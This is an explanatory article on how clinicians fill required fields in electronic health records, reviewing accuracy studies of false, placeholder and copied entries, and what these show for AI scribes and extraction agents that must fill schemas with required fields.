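# Lessons from required fields in electronic health records for AI systems that fill forms

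## What is a required field, and why do medical records have so many?

An electronic health record is the computer file in which a hospital or clinic records what its staff learn about a patient and do for them. Clinicians (doctors, nurses and others who treat patients) write part of it as ordinary prose and enter the rest into forms. A required field on a form must hold a value before the clinician can submit the form or take the next step. The software checks that the value is there but usually can't check that it is true, and medical researchers have found many false, copied or meaningless entries in records that passed the first check. AI systems built on language models now fill in the same kinds of forms, in clinics and elsewhere, so the medical experience is relevant to them too.

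### The parts of a form

The screen below shows a request for a CT scan of the abdomen, with a short note attached. The screen is invented, but its parts are ordinary.

| On the screen | What it holds | Kind of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for scan * | "Pain, right side, 3 days" | Required field, free text |
| Pregnancy status * | Pregnant / Not pregnant | Required field, closed list |
| Previous surgery | (empty) | Optional field, free text |
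| History | Two paragraphs from the note of 3 March | Copy-forward |
| Examination | "Alert. Lungs clear. Abdomen soft." | Auto-filled text |
| Submit | Grey until both starred fields hold a value | Hard stop |

The stars mark the required fields. "Reason for scan" takes free text, meaning whatever the clinician types. "Pregnancy status" is a closed list, which programmers call an enum, and accepts only the listed values. This list lacks an escape option, a permitted value for answers that are unknown, not asked or not documented, so a clinician who forgot to ask has no truthful choice. The grey button is a hard stop, which blocks an action, here the order, until the user responds as required.

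The history and examination are part of a template, a note with preset headings and often ready-made text that the clinician edits. Auto-filled text is text the software inserts by default, here a set of normal findings that stay in the note unless somebody changes them. Copy-forward means reusing text from an earlier note, either by copying and pasting or with a built-in function. Neither auto-filled text nor copy-forward is strictly a required field, but they matter here because they are the quickest ways to fill a form that requires a lot of information.

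Structure has advantages. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, notes that standard medical vocabularies can prevent inaccurate entries and that templates can make notes more legible and complete. It also warns that rigid drop-down lists may keep clinicians from telling a patient's whole story. AHRQ estimates that about 80 percent of the record is unstructured, counting notes, images and signals from monitors. Much of what doesn't fit the structured fields ends up in the unstructured part.

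### Who wants the field

Different people use the same medical record for different purposes. The next clinician reads it to learn what happened to the patient, and an insurer reads it to decide what to pay. Managers and regulators count its entries to measure quality or check compliance, and a court may treat it as evidence. *Data Collection Theory in Healthcare Research*, a guide for people who reuse clinical data, therefore advises them to find out first why the data was collected.

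The person who wants a field is often not the person who fills it in. In his essay *5 ways to improve 'required fields' in the #EHR*, Gregory Schmidt, a physician who works on the design of electronic records, lists the people who make fields mandatory: doctors, lawyers, department and hospital administrators, the quality improvement team, researchers, and committees. Sometimes the only reason is that the old paper form had the question. Making a field mandatory takes little thought, Schmidt observes, and nobody seems to remove one afterwards. That probably explains most of why there are so many. Adding a field takes its sponsor almost no effort, but clinicians spend minutes on it every time the form comes up.

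Governments add fields as well. In 1995 and 1997, the US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for older people, published rules that tied physicians' payment to what they documented in their notes (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, 2019). Starting in 2011, the "meaningful use" programme paid US hospitals and clinicians to adopt electronic records and to enter specific items, such as smoking status, in a form that a computer could count.

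The list of answers that a field accepts can also be shaped by things outside the consultation. Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues (2017), in *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage*, filmed staff at a Dutch university hospital as they used its software. One patient mentioned knee surgery from 2003. The form required the exact type of operation, which neither patient nor physician knew, and did not accept "knee surgery", because hospital policy limited the list to operations the hospital performed. Another physician wanted to prescribe 3.75 mg of prednisone, one and a half tablets, but the form offered only 2.5 or 5 mg. The researchers traced this apparently technical limit to a policy of drawing the list from the pharmacy's inventory. Diagnosis codes have a similar gap on a much larger scale. AHRQ points out that there is no code for "I don't know", although doubt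 about the diagnosis is a normal part of medicine.

In extreme cases, billing is almost the only purpose of the record. *Patients without records and records without patients*, a study of primary care in rural China, describes township clinics that used electronic records almost exclusively to claim insurance money. If a patient had no insurance number, or had used up the year's allowance, a doctor might open the record under a relative's number. Anyone who later analysed those files would find visits by people who had never come in. In *Caring for the patient, caring for the record*, Swinglehurst and Greenhalgh (2015) complained that the enthusiasm for large medical datasets comes with little attention to how the data get onto the record.

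### What paper allowed

Paper forms had mandatory questions too. Schmidt describes a radiology request with a box headed "MUST COMPLETE FOR ALL EXAMS", which asked for the patient's weight, height, last menstrual period and whether she was breastfeeding. Almost everybody except brand new medical students left it blank. Experienced clinicians wrote something when it mattered, for example when a patient might be pregnant and the scan involved a high dose of radiation. Schmidt admits this was not safe, since people who always skip a box will also skip it when it matters. But a blank at least shows the reader that nobody answered. A required field on a screen can't be left blank, and Schmidt believes, from watching colleagues in dozens of hospitals, that clinicians who lack the data make it up. This is one physician's testimony, without a count of how often it happens.

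Medical records were poor before they were electronic, though, and the best account of why they stay that way is about paper records. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel and his team spent several years at the psychiatric outpatient clinic of the University of California, Los Angeles, trying to learn from its files how the clinic chose which applicants to treat. They mostly failed, and in 1967 Garfinkel published an essay on the failure, "Good" organizational reasons for "bad" clinic records, which later appeared in German as *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (2000).

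The team had 661 cases and let its coders, who had degrees in sociology, infer what a file did not state. The coders could determine a patient's sex in 99.5 percent of cases and age in 91 percent, but they found nothing on occupation in 56 percent or on education in 61 percent. The team gave up on income and birthplace.

Part of the explanation is that some facts take more effort to collect. Staff can record age and sex at a glance, but a job history takes an interview, and staff who collect facts for some unknown future purpose have little reason to conduct one. Garfinkel thought that more money and stricter managers would not fix the main problem, which is that a form also sets rules for reporting, and those rules do not always fit the case. In his example, a clinician faces a yes-or-no question and knows that either answer would distort what happened. The clinician could write a note in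 the margin, but the same problem comes up with so many questions and patients that the notes would never end. A conscientious clinician may therefore tick a box that misdescribes the patient because they want to be useful to whoever designed the form. Others use informal, hidden reporting practices, which let them get on with their other duties and keep management conveniently misinformed.

A file can be read as an actuarial record, like a record of loan repayments, from which any instructed reader can work out the balance and see at once if an entry is missing. It can also be read as what Garfinkel called a contractual record, a store of material from which the clinic could later show, if asked, that it had dealt with the patient properly. The UCLA files were such poor data that the team wondered why staff kept them so diligently, but they made sense as a reserve of evidence to a colleague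 who knew the people and the routines. The files nearly always named the clinician who held the intake interview, which fits the contractual reading, although a tracking sheet that the researchers had added to the folders may partly explain this.

The essay covers one clinic, and its figures count blanks. Nobody compared the files with what happened in the consulting room, so we can't tell from it how many entries were false. It does show that when information was missing on paper, the space was left empty. If a hard stop had required an answer about education, someone would have had to enter one for each of the six in ten patients whose answer was blank, whether or not anyone had the information.

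### Four faults, and how to detect them

If the clinician filling in the CT request never asked about pregnancy but picks "Not pregnant", that is a false entry, a recorded statement that the visit or source document does not support, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. It is still a false entry if the patient happens not to be pregnant, because the record implies that somebody found out. A full stop typed under "Reason for scan" is a placeholder entry, a value entered only to get past the field, and most readers will recognise it as such. The history from 3 March is copied text. Every word may still be correct, but a reader cannot tell whether anyone asked again. If the patient mentioned kidney disease, which matters for the dye used in many CT scans, and nobody wrote it down, that is an omission, something relevant that was said or done but not recorded.

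Hospitals often judge forms by their completion rate, the share of fields that contain any value. False entries, placeholders and copied text all raise this rate. Leaving out a fact doesn't lower the rate if the form has no field for it.

To find errors in a record, researchers need independent evidence to check it against, called a reference standard. They can then measure omissions and false entries separately. Sensitivity is the share of things done that the record shows, so it falls with every omission. False entries lower specificity, which is the share of things not done that the record correctly leaves out. The two measures can differ widely. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* includes a comparison of notes with audio recordings in which the notes had a sensitivity of 31 percent and a specificity of 99 percent for advice on smoking.

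Direct observation is the most thorough standard and the most expensive. Berdahl and colleagues had trained observers follow emergency physicians from room to room with a checklist of examination steps, while the people who coded the notes did not know what the observers had seen. Observers can see whether a physician used a stethoscope before writing "lungs clear to auscultation", but they cannot confirm the glance that is enough for "respirations unlabored". For 272 of the 1,701 body systems in the examination notes, the physician had written nothing that an observer could confirm or refute. People may also behave better when watched, so the researchers told the physicians that they were taking part in a time-and-motion study. Three of the twelve withdrew their data, citing privacy, when they learned the real purpose.

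Recordings let a second reviewer replay a disputed moment. *Lost in transcription* used small cameras to record 135 encounters on surgical ward rounds, and *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* used 49 recorded visits to clinics for US veterans. Audio misses whatever a clinician does in silence, so Berdahl and colleagues relied on it only for the review of systems and sent observers to watch the physical examination. The review of systems is the part of a note that lists the symptoms asked about, grouped by body system. Cameras and observers can both miss facts a clinician learned elsewhere, such as from a referral letter or a phone call, and an entry based on those facts will look unsupported to anyone who checked only what happened in the room.

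A cheaper method is to survey the patients again and compare their answers with the entries. Patients forget, their circumstances change, and they may tell an interviewer more or less about alcohol than they told the doctor, so a mismatch does not show which version is wrong. Most patients also cannot tell whether a doctor listened for a heart murmur or just rested the stethoscope on their chest. Some researchers instead send in standardised patients, who are trained to present a known case. The researchers then know the facts in advance, but the method works poorly for emergencies or for patients whom the clinic has treated for years.

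The easiest way to check an entry in a chart is to compare it with another part of the same chart. A program can search a million records for notes of a normal left foot in patients who have lost that foot. But this method finds only contradictions, so it misses errors that a clinician copied from one section to the other. It could also miss a Chinese township record filed under a cousin's insurance number, because such a record could be consistent throughout.

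### Forms for machines

An AI scribe is software that turns a clinical conversation into a draft note. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* describes a simple version of this process. The researchers recorded 14 simulated visits, had the audio transcribed, and gave the model each transcript with a one-line instruction to write a note in SOAP format, which has four headings that most clinicians know from training: subjective, objective, assessment and plan. Because this format is a template, it includes a heading for objective findings even if nobody examined the patient. Evaluators of scribes have scored false entries and omissions separately, as researchers on human notes do. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* scores notes on "accuracy", meaning freedom from errors and inventions, and "comprehensiveness",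 meaning freedom from gaps.

An extraction agent is an AI system that reads documents and writes values into the fields of a form or database. It sees no screen. Its form is a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, their permitted values and which of them are required. The top half of the CT request would look roughly like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reason_for_scan":  {"type": "string"},
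    "pregnancy_status": {"type": "string",
                         "enum": ["pregnant", "not pregnant"]},
    "previous_surgery": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
  },
  "required": ["reason_for_scan", "pregnancy_status",
               "previous_surgery"]
}
```

Software records a blank as "null", which only the question about surgery permits here. If a referral letter doesn't mention pregnancy, an agent reading it must choose between two permitted values with no evidence for either, like the clinician who forgot to ask. Developers sometimes create this situation unintentionally. In the forum thread *API rejects valid JSON schema*, a developer asked why OpenAI's software refused a schema with an optional field, and the reply quoted the company's rule that all fields must be required. To make a field effectively optional, a developer has to add null to its permitted types.

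Schemas can also require a minimum number of items in a list. *Padding to k* (2026) reports experiments with such schemas, where a list may need five items even though the document contains only two relevant facts.

Software can enforce these rules on a model more strictly than a hospital can enforce them on a clinician. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs*, the model's answer will always follow the schema, so it will never omit a required field or use a value outside a closed list. The guide does provide for refusals, but on safety grounds. A clinician at a hard stop can still phone the patient or postpone the request until the next visit, while an extraction agent can do so only if a developer has built in those options.

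## What do clinicians enter when a field must be filled?

In 2019, New York State began asking hospitals to record whether admitted patients had jobs and how they got to work. Hospitals could decline, but Northwell Health took part and added the question to its emergency department software, where clinicians could not admit a patient without answering it. In *Meaningless Use*, Guilherme, Iyeke and colleagues (2023) checked the answers at one hospital, Long Island Jewish Medical Center.

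### The employment question

The screen offered eight buttons: unemployed, disabled, retired, homemaker, employed, self-employed, student and "N/A". A clinician who chose "employed" or "self-employed" then had to type in the occupation and pick a means of transport from a second list. The researchers sampled 100 patients admitted in the last three months of 2022 and compared each clinician's entry with the registration desk's record for the same patient. Registration clerks consistently ask every patient, or a relative, whether the patient works, what job they do and for whom, because the hospital needs the answers to get paid.

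Clinicians chose "N/A" for 92 of the 100 patients and "retired" for the other eight. Seven of the "retired" entries matched the registration desk's. The completion rate was 100 percent because the software required an entry, but only 7 percent of the entries agreed with the reference standard.

All seven matching entries came from one physician, and the eighth entry, which was wrong, came from another. Guilherme and colleagues conclude that the data clinicians did enter was accurate, but seven entries by one doctor are weak evidence for that. "Retired" is also the easiest answer to guess from a patient's age, and it leads to no further questions. The doctor may well have asked each patient, but nobody can tell from the entries.

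The paper is also unclear about how many of the 100 patients had jobs. In their results, Guilherme and colleagues report that registration listed 16 people as employed, one as self-employed, one as a student, one as a homemaker and 81 as unemployed, retired or unknown. In their discussion, they count 19 employees and 16 self-employed people, 35 in all. Nothing else in the paper resolves the discrepancy. On either count some patients had jobs, but the clinicians' field didn't show a job for any of them.

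Whether the 92 entries were false depends on what "N/A" meant. It can mean "not applicable", which is wrong for a bus driver with chest pain, or "not available", which is true if nobody asked. The researchers interviewed 45 clinicians who did not routinely fill in the field properly, and nearly all said the information was irrelevant, not applicable, or unrelated to the visit. Many of them therefore seem to have meant that the question did not apply to their own work. One worried instead that somebody might use the data to discriminate against patients who looked unable to pay. "N/A" thus served as a kind of escape option, which a form like this needs. But as Guilherme and colleagues point out, an official who took it to mean "unemployed" would conclude that the hospital had no working patients. A button labelled "not asked" would have been just as quick to press and much harder to misread.

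The researchers also tested whether clinicians entered worse data when the department was busy, and found no significant difference between admissions before and after noon. This doesn't rule out time pressure, because the hour is a crude measure of how busy a doctor is. With only seven matching entries, all from one person, the test also had little chance of detecting a difference.

The hospital already had the answer from its registration desk. That data goes into the same medical record, but the software stores it separately from the clinician's field. An emergency department doctor who did ask would therefore have been repeating a question from earlier that day on behalf of a state agency.

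### The reason for an antibiotic

Clinicians fill some required fields much more accurately. One example is the indication, or reason, for a prescription, which hospitals need to know if they want to reduce the misuse of antibiotics. At the University of Illinois hospital in Chicago, anyone prescribing an antibiotic for an outpatient had to tick an indication on a list of common infections, or choose "other" and type one. Papanikolla, Bursua and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the accuracy of a mandatory indication field*, randomly sampled 350 of 4,323 such prescriptions, and one investigator read the note from each visit. The indication on the prescription agreed with the infection in the note in 324 cases (92.5 percent).

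Most of the other 26 entries had only minor problems. In ten, the prescriber had chosen "other" and typed a reason that matched the note, although the list contained a suitable option. Those entries were true but harder to count, and including them brings the share of true entries to about 95 percent. In eight of the 16 wrong entries, the prescriber had confused urinary tract infections with genital tract infections.

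The hospital revised the list in response. It replaced "genital tract infection" with "sexually transmitted infection", which is harder to mistake for a bladder infection, and split the urinary option into cystitis (the bladder) and pyelonephritis (the kidneys). It also separated ear from sinus infections. It dropped "surgical site infection", which prescribers had picked for only one patient and which was already covered by "skin and soft-tissue infection". Papanikolla and colleagues don't report a second check, so the effect of these changes is unknown.

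Earlier studies of hospital inpatients, which Papanikolla and colleagues summarise, found similar rates. Patel and colleagues found that 43 of 50 indications (86 percent) were accurate, and estimated that one more option on the list would have raised this to 92 percent. Heil and colleagues found 90 percent agreement in a children's intensive care unit and an adult ward. Van den Broek and colleagues found rates between 78.2 and 96.7 percent in three Dutch hospitals. Timmons and colleagues reported the lowest rates, 74 to 80 percent, and the prescribers in their study often could not find the true reason on the list.

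Most of these studies only compared one part of a chart with another, and the same person had usually written both. A doctor who gives an antibiotic for what is probably a cold, and ticks "sinusitis", is likely to write "sinusitis" in the note as well. This test is much easier to pass than that of Berdahl and colleagues, who had observers in the examination room. Heil and colleagues used a somewhat harder test than chart comparison, since infectious disease physicians reviewed each case independently two or three days after the order. Chart comparison still has some value, because the field is meant to record why the doctor prescribed the drug, and the doctor's own note is fair evidence of that, whatever the patient turned out to have. The Chicago figure shows that prescribers weren't clicking at random, but it is much weaker evidence that the patients had the infections.

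### The same question with a gate behind it

*Redesign of computerized decision support to improve antimicrobial prescribing* (Baysari, Del Gigante and colleagues, 2017) reports far worse answers from a field that collected the same information at a 320-bed teaching hospital in Sydney. The hospital colour-coded its antimicrobials, which are drugs used against bacteria, viruses and fungi. Doctors could prescribe green drugs freely and needed approval for red ones. They needed approval for orange drugs only if the use was not on a list, so the indication they entered determined whether they could carry on or had to contact the doctor in charge of antimicrobial use.

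When a doctor ordered an orange drug, an alert listed the one to fourteen approved indications and required the doctor to type something in a comment box before continuing. If an approved indication applied, the doctor was supposed to type its number. Otherwise, the doctor was supposed to type the real indication and seek approval, but the software accepted any text.

Pharmacists compared the entries with the paper progress notes. Before the hospital changed anything, the two matched in 210 of 332 orders, or 63 percent. That figure overstates the field's accuracy, because the researchers could only assess orders with a recognisable indication in both places. Across the whole study, 290 of 1,089 orders had no recognisable indication in the computer, despite the hard stop. Some doctors had typed something vague, such as "ICU", or nonsense, such as "fsdf". Others had deleted the indication from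 a ready-made order. Of all 1,089 orders, including those where the problem was in the notes, 375, or about a third, had an indication that matched the notes.

The hospital then built the approved indications into ready-made orders for a randomly chosen half of the orange drugs, so that a doctor would choose a dose and a reason together from a list. The share of accurate indications fell from 58 to 38 percent for these drugs and from 80 to 77 percent for the other half, which the hospital left alone. The difference between the two declines could have been chance (p = 0.1), but there was no improvement. In interviews, doctors said they scanned the list for the right dose and frequency and clicked on it, whatever indication was attached.

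Each additional indication in the list of options was associated with 9 percent lower odds that the recorded one was accurate (95 percent confidence interval, 6 to 13 percent). Odds are the ratio of accurate to inaccurate entries, and the 9 percent reduction compounds with each added option. If 80 percent of entries are accurate with a short list, the odds are 4 to 1. With ten more options, the odds would be 4 × 0.91¹⁰, or about 1.56 to 1, and accuracy would be 61 percent.

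Baysari and colleagues suggest that a long list overloads a doctor who has little time. This is plausible, and some of the doctors they interviewed complained about scrolling, but the researchers did not assign list lengths at random. A drug with fourteen approved uses differs from a drug with one in other ways, and a longer list also contains more wrong answers that will let the doctor proceed.

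Many of the false entries were almost certainly deliberate, judging by interviews with eleven doctors, ten of them junior. They described choosing an approved indication that only partly fitted, because contacting the approving doctor meant leaving the prescription half finished. Some had senior colleagues who expected the drug without delay, and a junior doctor was in no position to argue with them about its indication. One said that to get past the alert, "you just have to hit a letter". They also believed that nobody read the entries. One doctor thought colleagues who typed nonsense were trying to get patients the right antibiotic, and that the software was in the way. None of the doctors described the false entries as cheating the patient.

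The two hospitals differ in many respects, and the Chicago study covered outpatients, but the most obvious difference between the fields is in the consequences of the answer. Papanikolla and colleagues mention no approval that depended on which box the Chicago prescribers ticked. In Sydney, a doctor who answered truthfully could face an interruption and an awkward conversation, and could avoid both without penalty by answering falsely.

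### Ways out of the form

A designer who knows that some cases won't fit a form can give users a way to say so. In *Handling anticipated exceptions in clinical care*, Zheng, Hanauer and colleagues (2011) called these features "exit strategies" and used computer logs to study how 54 clinicians used them over twelve months in a primary care practice at a Pittsburgh hospital. According to *JAMIA*, HealthExec's news report on the study, clinicians used an exit for 6.9 percent of problems and diagnoses, 10.7 percent of prescriptions, and 4.1 percent of notes on the review of systems and the physical examination.

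Clinicians used one of the exits, called "Zero Code", for facts that the form had no place for, such as that a patient was taking no medication at the time. On the problem list, they quite often used it to express uncertainty, so it served as the code for "I don't know" that AHRQ complained was missing.

Zheng and colleagues judged that clinicians in Pittsburgh used the exits judiciously rather than for everything. Use didn't rise or fall with the number of visits or as the system matured, which suggests that the awkward cases were a permanent part of the work and had little to do with learning the software. But clinicians also used the exits for many things they could have entered in the proper field, and they never amended a considerable share of the temporary or incomplete entries. The researchers had only the logs, so they had to infer the reasons.

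Stephen Persell and colleagues studied a case where the temptation was greater. Physicians whose treatment departed from a guideline could record a medical exception, which turned an apparent lapse in quality into a justified decision. According to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*, a news report on that study, 94 percent of the exceptions were appropriate. Doctors could have excused almost anything this way, but most seem to have used the option as intended.

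### What a hard stop gains

Hard stops also have benefits. In a 2018 systematic review, Powers and colleagues concluded that hard stops have an important role because they can effectively prevent a clinician from taking a specific action, TechTarget reports. If the action is dangerous, preventing it matters more than the quality of the data. They also warned that designers who don't test a hard stop with its users are more likely to cause unintended harm. Two of the reviewed studies reported that clinicians accepted the intervention well, and one of the two attributed this to how rarely the stops appeared.

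For *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (2021), Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues interviewed 17 people at a Dutch hospital that had installed a new record system two years earlier. One nurse saw a warning about checking allergies so often that she had stopped reading it. She said that if it came up twice a year, she would remember that she did need to ask about allergies.

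A physician at the same hospital described a warning about a patient's medication that repeated one from four weeks earlier and blocked any prescription until somebody entered new data. "You are just going to make it up", the physician said. Another nurse, or possibly the same one, described recording when she emptied a catheter bag. The software closed the day at 10 pm, so when she emptied the bag at 11, she entered 9:59 to keep the next day from beginning with alarms. She thought the difference was negligible, and medically it may be. The researchers only heard about such entries in these interviews and did not observe any themselves.

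Researchers watched two physicians start a "patient visit" in the computer before the patient had arrived, because the software allowed orders for blood tests only during a visit and the physicians wanted the tests ready in time. This false entry helped the patient, but if the patient didn't turn up, the hospital had already begun to bill for a visit and tests that never took place.

The benefits of a required indication are better documented. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* (Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies of software that prompted or forced prescribers to give an indication. Six of the eight studies that measured whether prescriptions were appropriate found an improvement. At one hospital, prescribers had to choose a drug and an indication before they received an approval number, and the share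 of patients who got ceftriaxone or cefotaxime inappropriately fell from 50 to 27 percent. At another, where a mandatory indication came with several other measures, the median stay fell from seven days to six, and mortality stayed the same.

Part of this improvement may be in what doctors record rather than in what they prescribe. Most of the studies called a prescription appropriate if the drug and its indication together followed a guideline, so a doctor could meet the standard by changing either one. In one study of drugs that suppress stomach acid, if a doctor chose an indication that the guideline rejected, the software advised the doctor to select an appropriate one or cancel the order. Orders with inappropriate indications became less common, but doctors prescribed as much of the drugs as before. Some doctors may have started treating different patients, but it seems at least as likely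 that some learned which indication to select.

The review cannot settle this, because only two of the 21 studies compared the accuracy of indications with and without an intervention. One was the Sydney study. In the other, by Timmons and colleagues, indications picked from a list were accurate less often than typed ones. So there is fairly good evidence that a required field changes what doctors prescribe, but poor evidence that it makes them record the true reason. A required field can change prescribing without producing accurate records, because even a doctor who ticks the wrong box has had to stop and think about why the patient needs the drug.

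### Over 90 percent screened

The US Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to former members of the armed forces, asks its outpatients three questions about drinking, called the AUDIT-C, that give a score from 0 to 12. A reminder in the electronic record prompts staff to ask the questions and stores the result. A high score triggers a second reminder, to counsel the patient about drinking. Williams, Achtmeyer and colleagues (2012) report in *Limitations to implementing alcohol screening with an electronic clinical reminder* that the clinics screen more than 90 percent of patients, which makes the system very successful if judged by completion rate.

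Katharine Bradley and colleagues (2011) compared the clinics' entries with answers to a mailed survey that asked the same three questions. They found 6,861 patients who had a clinic score on file and had answered the survey within 90 days. According to the summary in *2012 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* (Rastegar, Kunins and colleagues, 2013), 765 patients screened positive (a score of 5 or more) on the survey and 390 did at the clinics. Of the 765, 61 percent had a negative result in their medical record.

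From these figures we can work out the rest of the comparison:

| | Survey positive | Survey negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic positive | about 298 | about 92 | 390 |
| Clinic negative | about 467 | about 6,004 | 6,471 |
| Total | 765 | 6,096 | 6,861 |

The two sources agreed for about 6,302 patients, or 92 percent, nearly the same as for the antibiotic field in Chicago. Here that figure means very little, because most patients don't drink heavily. A clinic that entered a score of zero for everyone without asking would have agreed with the survey 89 percent of the time. Measured against the survey, the clinics' sensitivity was 39 percent and their specificity about 98 percent. Anyone auditing a field where one answer is much more common than the rest should look at these two numbers separately, because overall agreement will be high even if staff enter the common answer for everyone.

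Changes in patients' drinking alone don't seem to explain the mismatch between the two screens. Ninety days is long enough for habits to change, but some people would have started drinking more and others less, so roughly equal numbers should have been positive on only one screen or only the other. Instead, about 467 people were positive only on the survey, and about 92 only in the clinic. The researchers' statistical model also took account of which screen came first. Kunins, in *Stepped-Up Alcohol Screening in the Veterans Affairs System*, lists the patient's race, the regional network that ran the clinic, and the survey score as factors independently associated with disagreement. Black patients had 2.1 times the odds of a mismatch. The odds ratio for the worst network was 11.7, although every network used the same questionnaire, which suggests that a lot depended on how local staff carried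 out the screening.

Williams and colleagues sent four researchers to nine clinics in the northwestern United States, where they followed 58 nurses and health technicians who saw 166 patients. The researchers observed 74 alcohol screenings, according to *Factors underlying quality problems with alcohol screening in routine care* (Williams, Achtmeyer and colleagues, 2013). Staff often looked uncomfortable. They apologised for the questions in advance or changed how they asked them, and when they asked aloud, they mostly did not use the questionnaire's wording. At some clinics, patients filled in a paper form and staff copied the answers into the computer.

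In the same 2013 report, 29 staff members at five other clinics said they thought alcohol was an important subject but had received no standard training in how or why to screen for it. They had learned about the reminder from an email, or from a colleague who showed them where to click. Many reworded the questions to put patients at ease. They were mainly looking for people dependent on alcohol, but the questionnaire is meant to identify a much wider group, including people whom a short conversation might still help.

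Unlike someone who types "fsdf", a nurse who softens a question and then enters the patient's reply is truthfully recording what the patient said. The record is still misleading, because the number looks like the result of a validated questionnaire that nobody administered as written. The staff may not be responsible for the whole gap, since Rastegar and colleagues suggest that the questions may work better when patients answer them alone.

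### Which fields get true answers

The New York clinicians said that the question had nothing to do with their work, which is one possible explanation for bad entries. Clinicians may also make bad entries because they don't know the answer, no permitted answer fits, or giving the true answer is too burdensome. The cases differ enough that we can compare these explanations.

| Entry | Matters to the task? | Clinician knows the answer? | A permitted answer fits? | What a true answer costs | How the entries held up |
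|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, New York | No | Only after asking | Yes | A question, and two more fields if the patient works | 7 of 100 matched |
| Reason for antibiotic, Chicago | Yes | Yes | Mostly | A click | 324 of 350 matched |
| Reason for antimicrobial, Sydney | Yes, but less than the dose | Usually | Not always | For unapproved uses, contacting another doctor | 210 of 332 matched, before the redesign |
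| Alcohol score, US veterans | Partly | Only after asking | Yes | An awkward conversation, and a second reminder if positive | 298 of 765 positives found |
| Time of emptying a catheter, Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Not after 10 pm | Alarms the next day | One nurse's account of a false time |

Relevance explains the difference between New York and Chicago. It doesn't explain Sydney, where the reason for the drug was as medically relevant as in Chicago, or the catheter field, which is highly relevant to a nurse's work. A question's relevance can also change. The Sydney doctors cared about giving the right drug in the right dose, and once they had that, the indication felt like paperwork.

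In other cases, clinicians don't know the answer. A doctor in Chicago who prescribes an antibiotic has just decided what the infection is, so they already know what to enter. The New York and veterans' fields require information that only the patient knows. Rank can matter too. Feather and colleagues describe junior doctors who copy out medication orders for inpatients without necessarily knowing what the drugs are for. A hard stop can make such a doctor enter a reason even if they don't know the real one.

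In Chicago, one pair of options with overlapping labels caused half of the real errors, though that was only eight of 350 entries. When the true answer is missing from the list, clinicians often use a free-text box or a "Zero Code" if the form has one.

The effort needed to give a true answer explains the most cases. Ignorance and poor options can both be seen as adding effort, since a clinician who doesn't know the answer has to go and ask, and one who can't find the right option has to type it or phone somebody. When the clinician knows the answer and the list contains it, answering takes very little effort. Feather and colleagues cite a survey in which prescribers estimated that a required indication added between one and twenty seconds, even though the form took three steps. Relevance affects how much effort a clinician is willing to make. An emergency physician might spend five minutes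 finding out what a patient is allergic to, but won't spend ten seconds on the patient's bus route.

It also matters whether a false answer has consequences. One of the Sydney doctors said, "No one ever follows up and no one ever gets pulled up." Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found something similar in the reasons clinicians give for dismissing a drug interaction warning. Some of the reasons left the matter to another person, although other users often could not see them. The Chicago prescribers answered honestly, but fear of being caught can't be the reason, since Papanikolla and colleagues describe their study as the first to check the accuracy of a required antibiotic indication in outpatient care.

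Some evidence suggests that effort alone doesn't explain what clinicians enter. The Pittsburgh clinicians could have escaped from far more fields than they did, and Persell's physicians could have excused many more lapses. In both cases the easy answer took one click, and most people didn't abuse it. Clinicians apparently care somewhat about keeping the record true, at least where it concerns their own medical judgement.

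The comparison is also rough, because the five entries come from different countries and different kinds of staff, and the researchers checked them against standards that varied widely in strength. Nobody has varied how hard it is to give a true answer while holding the rest constant. The Sydney redesign comes closest, and its failure is consistent with the explanation. The hospital made the approved indications easier to find, but a doctor with an unapproved one still had to stop and ask for permission. A better test would be to drop the approval step for a random half of the orange drugs, keep the required field, and see whether the indications entered for those drugs became more accurate.

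## How much of a templated note describes things that did not happen?

New York's employment field required one fact, which the clinician had to enter. A templated note covers dozens of symptoms and examination steps, and the software often fills in a normal answer for each. If clinicians tend to give whichever answer takes the least effort, such notes should contain many false entries. Leaving "ears normal" in the text takes no effort, while deleting it takes a few seconds and examining the ears takes a minute.

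Checking whether a note describes what happened requires someone to watch the visit, which doctors tend to resist. Berdahl and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to measure the accuracy of doctors' electronic notes by observing the doctors at work when they published their study of emergency physicians in 2019.

### What the observers confirmed

The observers shadowed nine residents (licensed doctors still training in a specialty) at two US teaching hospitals between 2016 and 2018. They watched ten visits per doctor at each hospital, 180 in all, under the guise of a time-and-motion study. Ten of the twelve observers were undergraduates. The researchers chose them from 28 applicants and taught them the common examination steps. All twelve observers scored above 97 percent on a video test. Two audio recorders captured the conversation, and a physician on the research team later listened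 for every symptom the doctor asked about or the patient brought up.

The researchers counted body systems, such as the skin or the heart and circulation, rather than single statements. The median note listed 14 systems as reviewed, but the median recording contained questions or remarks about only five. For the physical examination, the median note described eight systems in a way that an observer could check, and the observers saw the doctor examine 5.5 of them.

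| Part of the note | Systems documented | Systems confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of systems | 1,961 | 755 | 38.5% |
| Review of systems, ignoring "all other systems negative" | 1,304 | 707 | 54.2% |
| Physical examination, checkable entries | 1,429 | 760 | 53.2% |

The first two rows differ because of one phrase. In 97 of the 177 notes with a usable review of systems, the doctor had written that all other systems were negative, or something equivalent. A typical doctor named about seven systems and then added the phrase, which the researchers took as a claim to have asked about all 14. Subtracting the second row from the first shows what the phrase contributed: 657 systems, of which the recordings confirmed 48, or about 7 percent. (The paper's subtotals for notes with and without the phrase come to 1,946 rather than 1,961, too small a gap to matter.)

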